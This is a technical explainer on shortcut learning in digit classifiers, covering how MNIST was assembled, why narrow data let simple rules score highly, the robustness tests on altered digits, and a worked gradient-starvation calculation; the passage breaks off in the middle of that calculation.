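# Shortcut learning from limited variety in training data: MNIST and richer datasets

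## What a shortcut is and how MNIST was made

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that works on the available data but fails when conditions change, even though the rule its builders intended would still work. For instance, a program that reads handwritten digits might tell a 0 from a 1 by checking for ink at the centre of the image, which works as long as every digit sits in the same place. Such a program can score almost perfectly on a benchmark (a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods) but fail on digits written off to one side.

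The best-known benchmark of this kind is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that dates from 1994. Accuracy on its standard test has reached 99.87 per cent, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026). *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that most researchers now think MNIST is too easy. Because its images differ from one another in only a few ways, many rules could produce a score that high, so the score doesn't show which rule a model learned.

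### Classifiers, filters and hidden activations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A greyscale image is stored as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, so an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers. In machine learning, programmers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights step by step until the formula gives the right label for most images in a training set, which is a collection of labelled images.

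An early machine called the perceptron is a simple example. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957. According to Hardt and Recht, it read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and sorted them into two classes. It multiplied each pixel value by a weight, added up the products, and chose one class if the sum was positive and the other if it was not. After each mistake it adjusted the weights slightly. To recognise ten digits, one can compute a separate sum for each digit, each with its own weights, and pick the digit with the largest sum. This method gets only 12 per cent of the MNIST test digits wrong, according to *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the collection.

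A neural network has layers of inner units between the pixels and the answer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The results for a given input are called hidden activations. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can treat ink in the top left corner differently from ink in the bottom right.

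A convolutional network instead uses filters, which are small grids of weights, say 5 by 5, that it slides over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, producing a map of how well each patch of the image matches the filter. A filter with positive weights in its left half and negative weights in its right half responds strongly along the right-hand edge of a vertical stroke, where ink lies to the left of blank paper. The same pattern turned by 45 degrees responds to diagonal edges. The first layer can therefore detect stroke orientation, the local direction of a pen stroke or of its edge.

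### Shortcuts as decision rules

The definition of a shortcut used here comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore sort the images correctly, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels or the object's location. People use shape. A fully connected network with three layers did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it had learned where stars and moons appear, so its performance fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location.

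Geirhos and colleagues place such a rule in a series of nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible decision rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. The set T contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these, such as a rule that merely memorises the training images, fail on anything new. The set I contains the rules in T that also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data. The set O contains the rules in I that also pass an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a source that differs from the training data in a known way. A shortcut is a rule in I but not in O. The core feature is the property that people want the label to depend on, here shape. A spurious feature is a property that goes with the label in the training data without determining it,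 here location.

No in-distribution test can separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because both pass, and the training images don't favour either one. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape to location. Yet it also says that networks always learn the easiest solution available, which would be a reason to expect one rule over the other. The two statements are consistent only if the preference comes from the network and its training procedure (a tendency known as simplicity bias) and not from the data. The easy solution here might be a single weighted sum, with positive weights for pixels in the top right and bottom left quarters and negative weights elsewhere, which separates the stars from the moons as long as each object stays within its quarter. Recognising a star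 anywhere by its points takes much more computation.

In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut, because a filter responds to a star in the same way wherever the star is. But this holds only for networks that discard the positions of those responses before classifying the image, and many convolutional networks for digits keep them.

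Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people intended, which the researchers concede is subjective, and on the test used. Randomising the size of the stars and moons breaks the rule that counts white pixels but not the location rule, while moving the objects can do the reverse. A network that passes one out-of-distribution test may still rely on a shortcut that only another test would expose.

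Animals take shortcuts too. One of the researchers had heard of an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, but were actually smelling the paint. The apparent ability was surprising because rats see colour poorly, and it disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### Few examples, little variety and false cues

A factor of variation is a property in which examples differ, such as slant, stroke thickness or colour. The variety of a dataset is how many values these factors take, and in how many combinations. A digit dataset could have too little variety, too few examples or a spurious feature without having the other two problems, but discussions of shortcuts often conflate the three.

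Suppose a hundred people from different countries write one digit each, ten people for each digit, with any pen and at any size and angle they like. This dataset is small but varied, and only shape correlates with the label, except by chance. Now suppose a single clerk writes 60,000 digits with one pen and in one style, each in the middle of its box. This dataset is large but lacks variety. Pen, paper and slant are the same for all ten digits, so none of them can predict the label. Finally, suppose thousands of writers produce a million digits in every size and style, but a printer's error puts all the sevens on yellow paper. This dataset is large and, apart from the paper, highly varied, but the paper's color is a spurious feature.

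The clerk's digits are the most relevant example for MNIST because they allow a shortcut even without yellow paper. Ink at a given pixel predicts the label rather well when every digit has the same position and size, but poorly when a digit can lie anywhere on the page. Holding a factor constant makes new features predictive and removes any pressure to learn a rule that would still work if that factor changed. Another 60,000 digits from the same clerk would not help, because their position and size would be the same too.

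### From census forms to digit images

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help find out whether machines could read handwritten census forms. NIST collected handwriting on a sample form with boxes to fill in. Each form asked for 130 digits, thirteen of each kind, as Wagstaff notes. The writers came from two very different groups, which NIST described in its report on a 1992 recognition contest. Of 3,400 permanent Census field workers, 2,100 filled in the form and returned it. The other group was 500 high-school students, who did it as a short exercise in a mathematics or science class. Software then cut the individual characters out of the scanned forms.

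Contestants received the Census digits for training and the student digits as the test, and most of them remarked that the student digits seemed harder. To measure the difference, NIST trained the same classifier separately on each group, using 450 writers and roughly 50,000 digits each time. After training on Census digits, it misclassified 1.7 per cent of other Census digits and 6.8 per cent of student digits. After training on student digits, it misclassified 3.8 per cent of other student digits and 3.5 per cent of Census digits. Training on student digits therefore prepared the classifier much better for the other group's writing. Part of the reason was the European seven, which has a bar through its stem and is far more common among the student digits. When Kodak, one of the contestants, added crossed sevens to the Census digits, its error on the contest's test fell from 4.7 to 4.1 per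 cent.

Training on student digits doubled the error on Census digits compared with training on Census digits, so NIST went a little too far in inferring that the student digits are a superset of the Census digits. It was more careful about why the Census set was less varied. It had extracted the Census digits with older software that often failed on touching or overlapping characters and delivered 9 per cent fewer digits, so the hardest ones may have been lost before training. Whether the writers or the software made the Census set less varied, it was not much smaller, so the cause hardly matters for separating the effects of variety and size.

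LeCun, Cortes and Burges built MNIST ("modified NIST") to remove this mismatch, reasoning that sensible conclusions should not depend on which part of the data is used for training. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) quotes the original recipe. It put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, nearly 30,000 in each, and filled both sets to 60,000 with Census digits. No writer appears in both sets. The makers later cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because the computers of the time were too slow for more. Mixing the two groups made comparisons between methods fairer, but it also replaced the NIST data's only out-of-distribution test, on unfamiliar writers from a different population, with an in-distribution one.

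The raw images were 128 by 128 pixels, each pixel either black or white. The makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box while keeping its proportions, which produced intermediate grey levels along the edges of strokes. They then placed the digit in a 28 by 28 pixel field, with the centre of mass of its ink in the middle. The files store 0 for background and 255 for full ink, so blank background adds nothing to a weighted sum of the pixel values. On LeCun and colleagues' page, 0 stands for white and 255 for black, but most software shows large numbers as bright, so people know MNIST as white digits on a black background.

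The exact program for these steps was lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed it by repeated guessing and matching, until they could trace each MNIST digit to its original in the NIST archive. Their dataset, QMNIST, identifies the writer of every digit and restores the 50,000 test images that MNIST's makers never distributed. A variant of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassified 1.08 per cent of the restored images, compared with 0.82 per cent of the public test set, and the ranking of the methods they tried hardly changed. Twenty-five years of repeated use had made the public test set only slightly less reliable. But the restored digits come from the same source as the public ones, so a rule that depends on careful centring passes both tests.

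Wagstaff counts 539 writers in the training set and 535 in the full test set of 60,000 images. The makers' own figure of about 250 training writers fits the students alone. The 10,000 public test images come from at most 250 students and, as Yadav and Bottou found, only 48 Census employees, whose very clean digits account for little of the total error. Each training writer contributed about 111 images on average, or eleven of each digit, so the training set's 60,000 images contain far fewer than 60,000 independent samples of handwriting.

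### What the procedure fixed and what it left free

Position hardly varies in MNIST, and classifiers come to depend on that. Because of a rounding error, the average centre of mass lies half a pixel away from the true centre of the image, and Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test. Height hardly varies either, since most digits are taller than they are wide and so fill the 20-pixel box from top to bottom. The background is always empty, there is no colour, and each image contains one digit that the software successfully separated from its neighbours. The digits are also mostly upright, although no step of the procedure rotated them, because people seldom write sideways or upside down when filling in boxes on a form.

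Much about the handwriting still varied. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) measures several of these factors from the images. It enlarges each digit, reduces it to pure black and white, and finds its skeleton, the line that runs along the middle of the strokes. The skeleton's length approximates the length of the pen's path. Stroke thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest edge. Thickness varies a good deal, partly because people use different pens and press more or less hard. MNIST's scaling of each digit to fill the box also turned some differences in size into differences in thickness, because enlarging a digit thickens its strokes.

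Slant, the lean of a whole digit, is the sideways shear that would make it upright. With x for the ink at the pixel in column i and row j, and ī and j̄ for the centre of mass, Castro and colleagues compute the angle

α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂), where S₁₂ = Σ x (i − ī)(j − j̄) and S₂₂ = Σ x (j − j̄)².

S₁₂ measures whether the ink drifts sideways from one row to the next, and S₂₂ measures how far it spreads vertically. Rows are numbered from top to bottom, so the minus sign makes a lean to the right positive. Slant here is one number for a whole digit, whereas stroke orientation varies within the digit. An upright 4, for example, contains both horizontal and vertical strokes. Because the sums include all the ink, α depends on the digit's shape as well as the writer's habit, so it can differ systematically between digits such as twos and sevens.

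Width also varies, because the scaling kept each digit's proportions, and so do the forms of the digits, such as crossed or plain sevens and open or closed fours. A network trained on MNIST therefore sees many handwriting styles, pen strokes and slants, but almost never a digit that is off-centre, small, coloured or set against a pattern. Many different rules would classify such digits correctly. Why does training settle on one rule rather than another? How can we tell which rule a network has learned from its behaviour, or from its filters and hidden activations? Do photographs, text and robot recordings, which vary in far more ways, prevent shortcuts or only make different ones possible?

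## How little suffices to read MNIST, and what breaks when the digits change

Because MNIST digits nearly all have the same height and sit in the same place, even a single pixel can be quite informative about the label. The data scientist David Robinson measured this in a short program, *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017). For each pixel and each pair of digits from 0 to 4, the program computes how often a random image of one digit has more ink at that pixel than a random image of the other, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means the pixel is useless for that pair, and 0 or 1 means it separates the pair perfectly. Robinson covered only ten of the 45 pairs and one image in twenty. Zalando Research, which made Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs, as a harder replacement for MNIST, nevertheless cited the program for the claim that one pixel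 distinguishes most pairs of digits "pretty well".

Luca France tested that claim on all 45 pairs in *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021). For each pair and each pixel, France fitted a logistic regression. With a single input, this amounts to choosing a brightness threshold and deciding which digit lies above it. France kept the pixel with the highest accuracy on the training images and measured its accuracy on separate images. Guessing would be right half the time. One pixel was right 99 per cent of the time for 0 against 1, the easiest pair, and 76 per cent for 3 against 5, the hardest. Only 15 of the 45 pairs reached 90 per cent, so Zalando's claim holds only if "pretty well" includes accuracies below that.

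The average image of each digit shows why the pairs differ so much. *Exploring handwritten digit classification*, a later post by Robinson on Variance Explained, shows that the average 1 is dark at the centre, where the average 0 is blank, while the averages of 4 and 9 differ only in a small region at the top. The ten averages can also be used as a classifier, by giving each new image the label of the nearest average. This rule labels about 82 per cent of the test digits correctly. It doesn't detect strokes, loops or corners, and like the one-pixel rule it would do much worse if the digits moved a few pixels to the side.

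One-pixel accuracy is a poor guide to how hard a whole classification task is. In France's results for Fashion-MNIST, one pixel separated 33 of the 45 pairs of classes with at least 90 per cent accuracy, more than twice as many as in MNIST, although standard methods make more mistakes on Fashion-MNIST when they have to choose among all ten classes. One-pixel accuracy depends on how consistently objects are framed in a dataset. Trousers and sneakers fill quite different parts of the frame, and one pixel separates them with 99 per cent accuracy. The figure falls to 67 per cent for coats and shirts, which fill nearly the same part.

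### Flat boundaries between digits

A weighted sum of all 784 pixels can do far more. Two digits are linearly separable if some weights w and constant b make w·x + b positive for every image x of one digit and negative for every image of the other. If we think of each image as a point in 784-dimensional space, the points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the two digits.

Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, worked out which digits such a boundary can separate, a question on which earlier sources had made conflicting claims. With y = 1 for images of one digit and y = −1 for images of the other, the boundary must satisfy

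y (w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every image x.

Requiring at least 1, rather than anything above 0, excludes no boundary, because we can always multiply w and b by a large enough number. These conditions form a linear program, a type of problem for which standard software either finds a solution or proves that none exists. That proof is the advantage over Rosenblatt's training procedure for the perceptron, which also eventually finds a boundary if one exists. If that procedure is still running after a million steps, nobody can tell whether it needs more time or there is no boundary to find.

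In the training set, a flat boundary can separate 38 of the 45 pairs of digits. The seven exceptions are 3 with 2, 5 or 8; 8 with 2 or 5; and 9 with 4 or 7. The digits 0, 1 and 6 can each be separated from any other single digit, but no flat boundary separates any digit from the other nine combined. Nor can any set of ten weighted sums, one for each digit, label the whole training set correctly. If one did, subtracting the sum for 3 from the sum for 2 would give a flat boundary between twos and threes, and none exists.

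A flat boundary with 785 adjustable numbers can often split a small set of points even if the labels are random, but this becomes very unlikely once there are well over twice as many points as adjustable numbers. Each pair of digits has about 12,000 training images, so the 38 separations in the training set reflect real differences between the digits. All 45 pairs are separable in the public test set, which Hajnal attributes to its small sample of about 2,000 images per pair.

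The test uses no neural network. It shows whether a linear boundary can separate the training images of two digits, but not which boundary a linear classifier will learn. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun et al. (1998) trained one weighted sum for each of the 45 pairs, combined the results and still got 7.6 per cent of the test digits wrong. The seven inseparable pairs account for some of those errors. But even for a separable pair, many boundaries fit the training images and classify other images differently. Hajnal found that the same 38 pairs stay separable after adding the test images to the training images, so for each of them some boundary fits both sets, but the training images alone don't determine which one.

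### Straightening the digits

One reason that weighted sums struggle is that people's handwriting leans by different amounts, which spreads the ink of each digit over more pixels. The slant angle that Castro and colleagues measured comes from the shear

m = S₁₂ / S₂₂,

the mixed second moment of the ink divided by the vertical one. To straighten a digit, we shift each row sideways in proportion to its distance from the centre of mass, so that ink in column i and row j moves to column i − m(j − j̄). This changes the mixed moment from S₁₂ to S₁₂ − mS₂₂, which is zero for exactly this value of m. After the shift, the ink no longer drifts to one side from top to bottom.

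For example, a stroke of three equally dark pixels in columns 3, 2 and 1 of rows 1, 2 and 3, counting rows from the top, leans to the right. The centre of mass is in column 2, row 2, so S₁₂ = (1)(−1) + (0)(0) + (−1)(1) = −2 and S₂₂ = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The shear is therefore −1, a slant of 45 degrees. Straightening moves the top pixel one column left and the bottom pixel one column right, which makes the stroke vertical.

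The formula can also give a slant for a digit that doesn't lean, such as a blocky seven with a bar across columns 1 to 3 of the top row and a vertical stem running down column 3 to row 3. Its centre of mass is at column 2.4 and row 1.6, which gives S₁₂ = 1.8, S₂₂ = 3.2 and m = 0.56, a leftward slant of 29 degrees. This happens because the bar puts ink at the top left and the stem puts ink at the bottom right, as in a digit that leans left. "Straightening" this seven would tilt its stem to the right but leave the bar level, because a shear only slides rows sideways. As Castro and colleagues point out, the shear angle generally differs from the angle by which one would have to rotate the digit.

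LeCun et al. straightened all of MNIST in this way, then trained and tested several methods on the result. The error of a linear classifier fell from 12 to 8.4 per cent. The error of a method that copies the label of the most similar training images fell from 5.0 to 2.4 per cent, and that of a fully connected network with 300 hidden units fell from 4.7 to 1.6 per cent. Adding randomly distorted digits, including sheared ones, to the training set instead lowered the same network's error only to 3.6 per cent. Removing the variation seems to have been easier than training the network to ignore it. However, LeCun et al. also cropped the straightened images from 28 by 28 pixels to 20 by 20, so some of the gain may come from the different framing.

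These gains don't show whether the original classifiers relied on slant. Slant can hurt a classifier by making images of the same digit look different, and it can help by differing between digits. Straightening removes much of both effects, so the change in error reflects only the balance between them. Because the error fell, the variation must have done more harm than the cue did good, but the classifiers may still have used the cue. LeCun et al. also trained new classifiers on the straightened digits, so their result doesn't show how the old ones worked. Testing that would require shearing only the test images for a classifier trained on ordinary digits.

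### Simple rules and trained networks

A network might classify digits by a rule as simple as one pixel, a weighted sum or an average image, but high accuracy alone can't establish this. Suppose that a simple rule and a network each get 99 per cent of 10,000 test digits right. Each makes 100 mistakes, so they must give the same answer on at least 9,800 images, however differently they work. Their agreement on ordinary test digits therefore doesn't show that they work the same way. But a network with 99 per cent accuracy can't simply be following the nearest-average rule, which is 82 per cent accurate, because the two must disagree on at least 17 per cent of the images. Something similar to that rule could still be one part of what the network computes.

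In one unusual case, researchers did show that networks follow a simple rule. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced each pixel of the training images with a random grey value with probability p, but left the labels correct. They then tested the networks on clean digits. At p = 0.75, people can barely recognise the training images, yet fully connected networks with three hidden layers still got 80 to 90 per cent of the clean test digits right. For very wide networks and p close to 1, the researchers derived an approximate formula for the score that a network gives to digit i:

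score ≈ constant + noise + B (1 − p) (N/C) · (1/d) Σ xₖ (x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ).

Here x is the test image, and the sum runs over its d pixels. N is the number of training images, C is the number of classes, and B is the same for every digit. The bracket is the average image of digit i minus the average of all training images, both taken before the corruption. The score is therefore high when the test image has ink where digit i typically has more than other digits, which is a form of the nearest-average rule.

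This is convincing because Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule from the training procedure, and their formula closely matched both the actual scores and the accuracy of ordinary-sized networks. But the result holds for networks whose training images were almost entirely noise. Networks trained on clean digits reach far higher accuracy than the rule can, so the formula doesn't describe ordinary MNIST networks.

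### Shifted, distorted and rotated digits

Changed digits make better tests because rules that give the same answers on ordinary test images can give different answers on changed ones. A network can fail such a test because it relied on a feature that predicted the label in training, such as ink at a certain pixel, and the change made that feature misleading. This should cause predictable mistakes, such as reading a shifted 0 as a 1 when its side lands on the centre pixel. A network can also fail because the images are so unlike the training set that its hidden activations take values they never had before, which makes its answer more or less arbitrary.

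In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) changed the test digits in fifteen ways, including noise, blur, shifts and scribbled lines. They chose these changes from 31 candidates because existing networks had trouble with them in different ways, and kept them mild enough that people could still read the digits. A small convolutional network trained on ordinary digits got 99.2 per cent of the ordinary test digits right and an average of 90.7 per cent across the fifteen changes. (Mu and Gilmer's own average of 91.2 per cent includes the unchanged digits.) Because of how the changes were chosen, neither average estimates how often a network would fail in everyday use. Shifting the digit and replacing its strokes with thin outlines drawn by an edge detector together account for more than half of the errors. The table gives the accuracy for six of the changes, before and after further training on changed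 digits.

| Change to the test digits | Ordinary training (%) | Further training on the other 30 changes (%) | Further training on this change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 56.3 | 87.4 | 99.1 |
| Outlines only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 99.1 |
| Inverted vertical stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 99.3 |
| Rotation | 93.7 | 94.3 | 99.1 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 99.4 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

The result for shifted digits is the best evidence here of a shortcut. Shifting a digit changes its position in the frame but not its strokes, thickness or contrast. MNIST's makers held position almost constant, and the network came to depend on it. The result for outlines is harder to interpret, since a network that has only seen solid strokes may fail on outlines simply because they are unfamiliar. The shear result bears on the question that straightening left open. Changing the slant at the strength Mu and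 Gilmer chose lowered this network's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so it can't have depended heavily on slant.

Further training on a change nearly always fixed the network's errors on that change, but the benefit carried over unevenly to changes left out of training. Training on the other thirty changes helped a lot with shifted digits, perhaps because several of the thirty also move the ink, but it made the network worse on scaled and striped digits. Averaged over all 31 changes, accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 per cent.

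Mu and Gilmer also tested networks that other researchers had trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. These networks did worse than the ordinary one. When the images were brightened, the ordinary network still scored 97.3 per cent, but one of the resistant networks fell to 10.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. Earlier work had found that one such network resisted the misleading changes by treating every pixel as either on or off, with a threshold near the middle of the range. Training meant to make the network more robust had thus taught it a new shortcut, which works because almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. If brightening lifts the blank background above the threshold, the digit disappears, which would explain the low score.

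A more recent test, also called MNIST-C, uses different changes, including snow and frost, at five strengths. Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, used it to compare ordinary networks with a method that matches each image's pattern of unit activity against a stored template for each digit. Zhang measured how much each method's error rose on changed digits, as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet, a standard convolutional network. The figure was 34.1 per cent for the template method, 52.1 per cent for a fully connected network and 99.9 per cent for ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network. But the template method already got 11.7 per cent of clean digits wrong, and measuring the rise in error can favour methods that start with a high error rate.

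Large rotations reduce accuracy much more than Mu and Gilmer's mild ones. In *GC-LIF* (2026), a convolutional network classified 99.2 per cent of upright digits correctly. Its average over four versions of the test set, upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, was 43.2 per cent, or about 24 per cent for the three turned versions alone. The network averages each filter's responses over the whole image before it classifies, which removes most information about where a stroke is but not about which way it runs. Training on rotated digits raised the four-version average to 96.3 per cent.

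Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a 6 turned upside down can look like a 9. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) makes this point about digits in general, but its own images use a printed font, in which the two digits look much more alike than in handwriting. The *GC-LIF* experiments suggest that ambiguity explains little of the drop. A second network in those experiments applies every filter in four orientations and keeps the strongest response, so it gives the same answer whichever way the digit is turned. Without any rotated training images, it got 97.9 per cent right in all four positions, so nearly all the turned digits must still contain enough information to identify them. It is debatable whether the ordinary network's failure counts as a shortcut, since people read digits upright and the network was not trained to do otherwise.

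### Digits from other collections

Differences that nobody designed as a test can raise the error just as much. EMNIST is a larger collection made from the same NIST handwriting, but its makers scaled the digits to fill more of the frame, and its files store them turned on their side. In *SOAK*, Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on each collection, tested it on the other, and compared its error with that of a model trained on the same collection as the test digits. With EMNIST in its stored orientation, training on the other collection raised the error by 73 to 75 percentage points, almost as much as training on images of clothing (78 to 85 points). With EMNIST turned upright, the increase was 37 to 39 points, which they attribute to the way EMNIST was prepared. A linear model ties each weight to a fixed pixel, so it can't adjust to a change in size, and these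 figures shouldn't be taken as typical of convolutional networks.

Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, tested LeNet on a much larger change, between MNIST and photographs of house numbers converted to greyscale. After training on MNIST, it got fewer than 20 per cent of the house numbers right. After training on house numbers, it got 55 to 58 per cent of the MNIST digits right, although it never reached 90 per cent on its own training images. Gabdullin attributes the difference to MNIST's smaller size, but the gap between 60,000 and 73,000 training images is too small to explain it convincingly. House numbers come in many fonts and colours, on many backgrounds, and often with parts of neighbouring digits in view. Their greater variety seems a better explanation, but the two collections differ in too many other ways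 for the experiment to isolate it. LeNet may also have failed on house numbers less because of shortcuts than because it had only seen blank backgrounds.

### Inverted contrast and unfamiliar images

The two causes of failure can be hard to separate, for example when the contrast is inverted by replacing each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x. Inversion keeps every edge in place, and people usually recognise the object as easily as before (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, 2017). Yet in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021), a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent on ordinary digits to 29.0 per cent on inverted ones.

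Contrast can't have been a false cue, because it was the same for all ten digits in training. But most of an MNIST image is blank, so inverting it raises the average pixel value from about 13 per cent of the maximum to about 87 per cent. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) proves that, for a small network without biases (the constants that units normally add to their weighted sums), the accuracies on ordinary and inverted digits can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If such a network reads ordinary digits well, it must fail on inverted ones. The argument is simple if pixel values run from −1 to 1 and each unit's output changes sign with its input. Inverting the image then reverses the sign of every score, so the digit that had the highest score gets the lowest.

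Two experiments suggest that convolutional networks fail on inverted digits mainly because the images are unfamiliar. The 2021 study on center-surround filters added fixed filters that detect bright spots on a dark surround and others that detect the reverse. Inversion roughly swaps the two sets of responses, so later layers receive familiar patterns, and the network got 93.9 per cent of inverted digits right without training on any. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a convolutional network trained only on ordinary digits got 28.3 per cent of inverted digits right. When the training set also included inverted images of nine of the digits, the network recognised inverted images of the tenth with 97.7 per cent accuracy, so it had evidently learned something about shape that survives inversion.

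Fully connected networks in the same experiment got 0 per cent of the tenth digit's inverted images right, whereas guessing would give 10 per cent. Every inverted image added to the training set showed one of the other nine digits, so a bright background became a false cue for "not the tenth digit". A network that used this cue would get every inverted image of the tenth digit wrong.

Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign that something misled the network, while moderate accuracy could also mean that the images were merely unfamiliar. Even if the network flags an image as unusual, both explanations remain possible. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), a method called CDEC got only 47.9 per cent of noisy digits right, compared with 90.3 per cent for another method that had also seen no noisy images in training. CDEC also scores its own uncertainty, and in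 a random pair of one noisy and one clean digit, the noisy one had the higher uncertainty score 93 per cent of the time. The noisy images were plainly unfamiliar to CDEC, but it might also have relied on a misleading feature.

The specific wrong answers a network gives are more informative than the number of mistakes. For instance, an inverted 0 is bright at the centre, so a network that recognises ones by a bright centre should tend to call it a 1. With ordinary digits, researchers must partly guess which features to check. They can avoid this by planting a false cue, such as a colour for each digit, and then testing the network on images where colour and shape disagree.

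## Why narrow data leave the choice of feature to the network

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels of the training images. Two rules that give the same outputs on all of those images have the same loss, so the data don't determine which one the network learns. This is called underdetermination. The rule it learns then depends on its architecture, its initialisation (the random weights it starts with) and its optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights).

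Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, describe the problem with a grid. For example, each image has one of three colours and one of three shapes, both numbered 1 to 3, and a network trains only on the three combinations in which the numbers match. The correct labels for these images are the same whether the task is to name the colour or the shape, so any weights that solve either task on all nine combinations have zero loss on the training images. No weights solve both tasks, because colour 1 with shape 2 needs a different answer for each. More images of the same three combinations would fit both solutions equally well, so only images of the six missing combinations can distinguish them.

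In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) use a thought experiment from earlier work in which a chess book marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network could answer perfectly on the book by learning either to play chess or to read arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because it leaves the network with almost no loss, so training stops teaching it chess, although the book contains everything it would need to learn the game.

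### Slant and shape under gradient descent

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that in some narrow collection every 7 leans right and every 1 leans left. Let y be 1 for a seven and −1 for a one. A model receives two numbers for each image: its shape, which equals y, and its slant, which equals 3y. Both predict the label perfectly, but slant is on a scale three times as large. The model computes

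score = a × shape + b × slant

and answers "seven" if the score is positive. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Here m = a + 3b for every image. The logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls when that weight grows. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step is

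a ← a + 0.2p and b ← b + 0.6p, where p = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

The factor p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5, and the first step raises a to 0.1 and b to 0.3. The margin is now 1 and p has dropped to 0.27, so the second step adds only 0.05 to a and 0.16 to b. The third adds 0.04 and 0.11. After 100 steps, a is 0.53, b is 1.59 and p is 0.005, so shape's weight is growing at a hundredth of its original speed.

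Slant's weight is always three times shape's weight, and it multiplies a number three times as large, so slant supplies nine tenths of the score. A seven that leans left therefore has a margin of 0.53 − 4.77 = −4.2, and the model calls it a one with almost 99 per cent confidence. If we train on shape alone, shape's weight, a, reaches 2.9 after the same 100 steps. When slant is included, a stays small because the model gets the answers right before a has grown much.

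Slant is no more informative than shape in this example. If we had recorded slant as 1 and −1, the two weights would have been equal. Switching to another loss that depends only on the score would keep the ratio at three to one, because any such loss multiplies both updates by the same factor.

This mechanism is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them, and the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues extended it to features that differ in strength. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The slant example fits this definition. If slant has scale B, then for any given margin m the weight on shape is m/(1 + B²),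 which falls from m/2 to m/10 as B rises from 1 to 3.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and training couples them, meaning that the same examples contain some of both. The proof covers two classes, two features and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights, known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Its "features" are directions computed from the network's gradients on the training set, and they need not correspond to slant or shape. But an ordinary network with 500 hidden units behaved similarly in a test where the points to be classified formed two interlocking curves. When a straight line could not separate the curves, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used one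 coordinate and ignored the other. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard penalties on the weights did not restore the curved boundary.

### Adding images in which slant and shape disagree

Now let one image in ten lean the wrong way, so that its shape is still y but its slant is −3y. The margin is m₁ = a + 3b for the other images and m₂ = a − 3b for these conflicting ones. With p₁ and p₂ for the corresponding probabilities of the wrong label, each step becomes

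a ← a + 0.2(0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂) and b ← b + 0.6(0.9p₁ − 0.1p₂).

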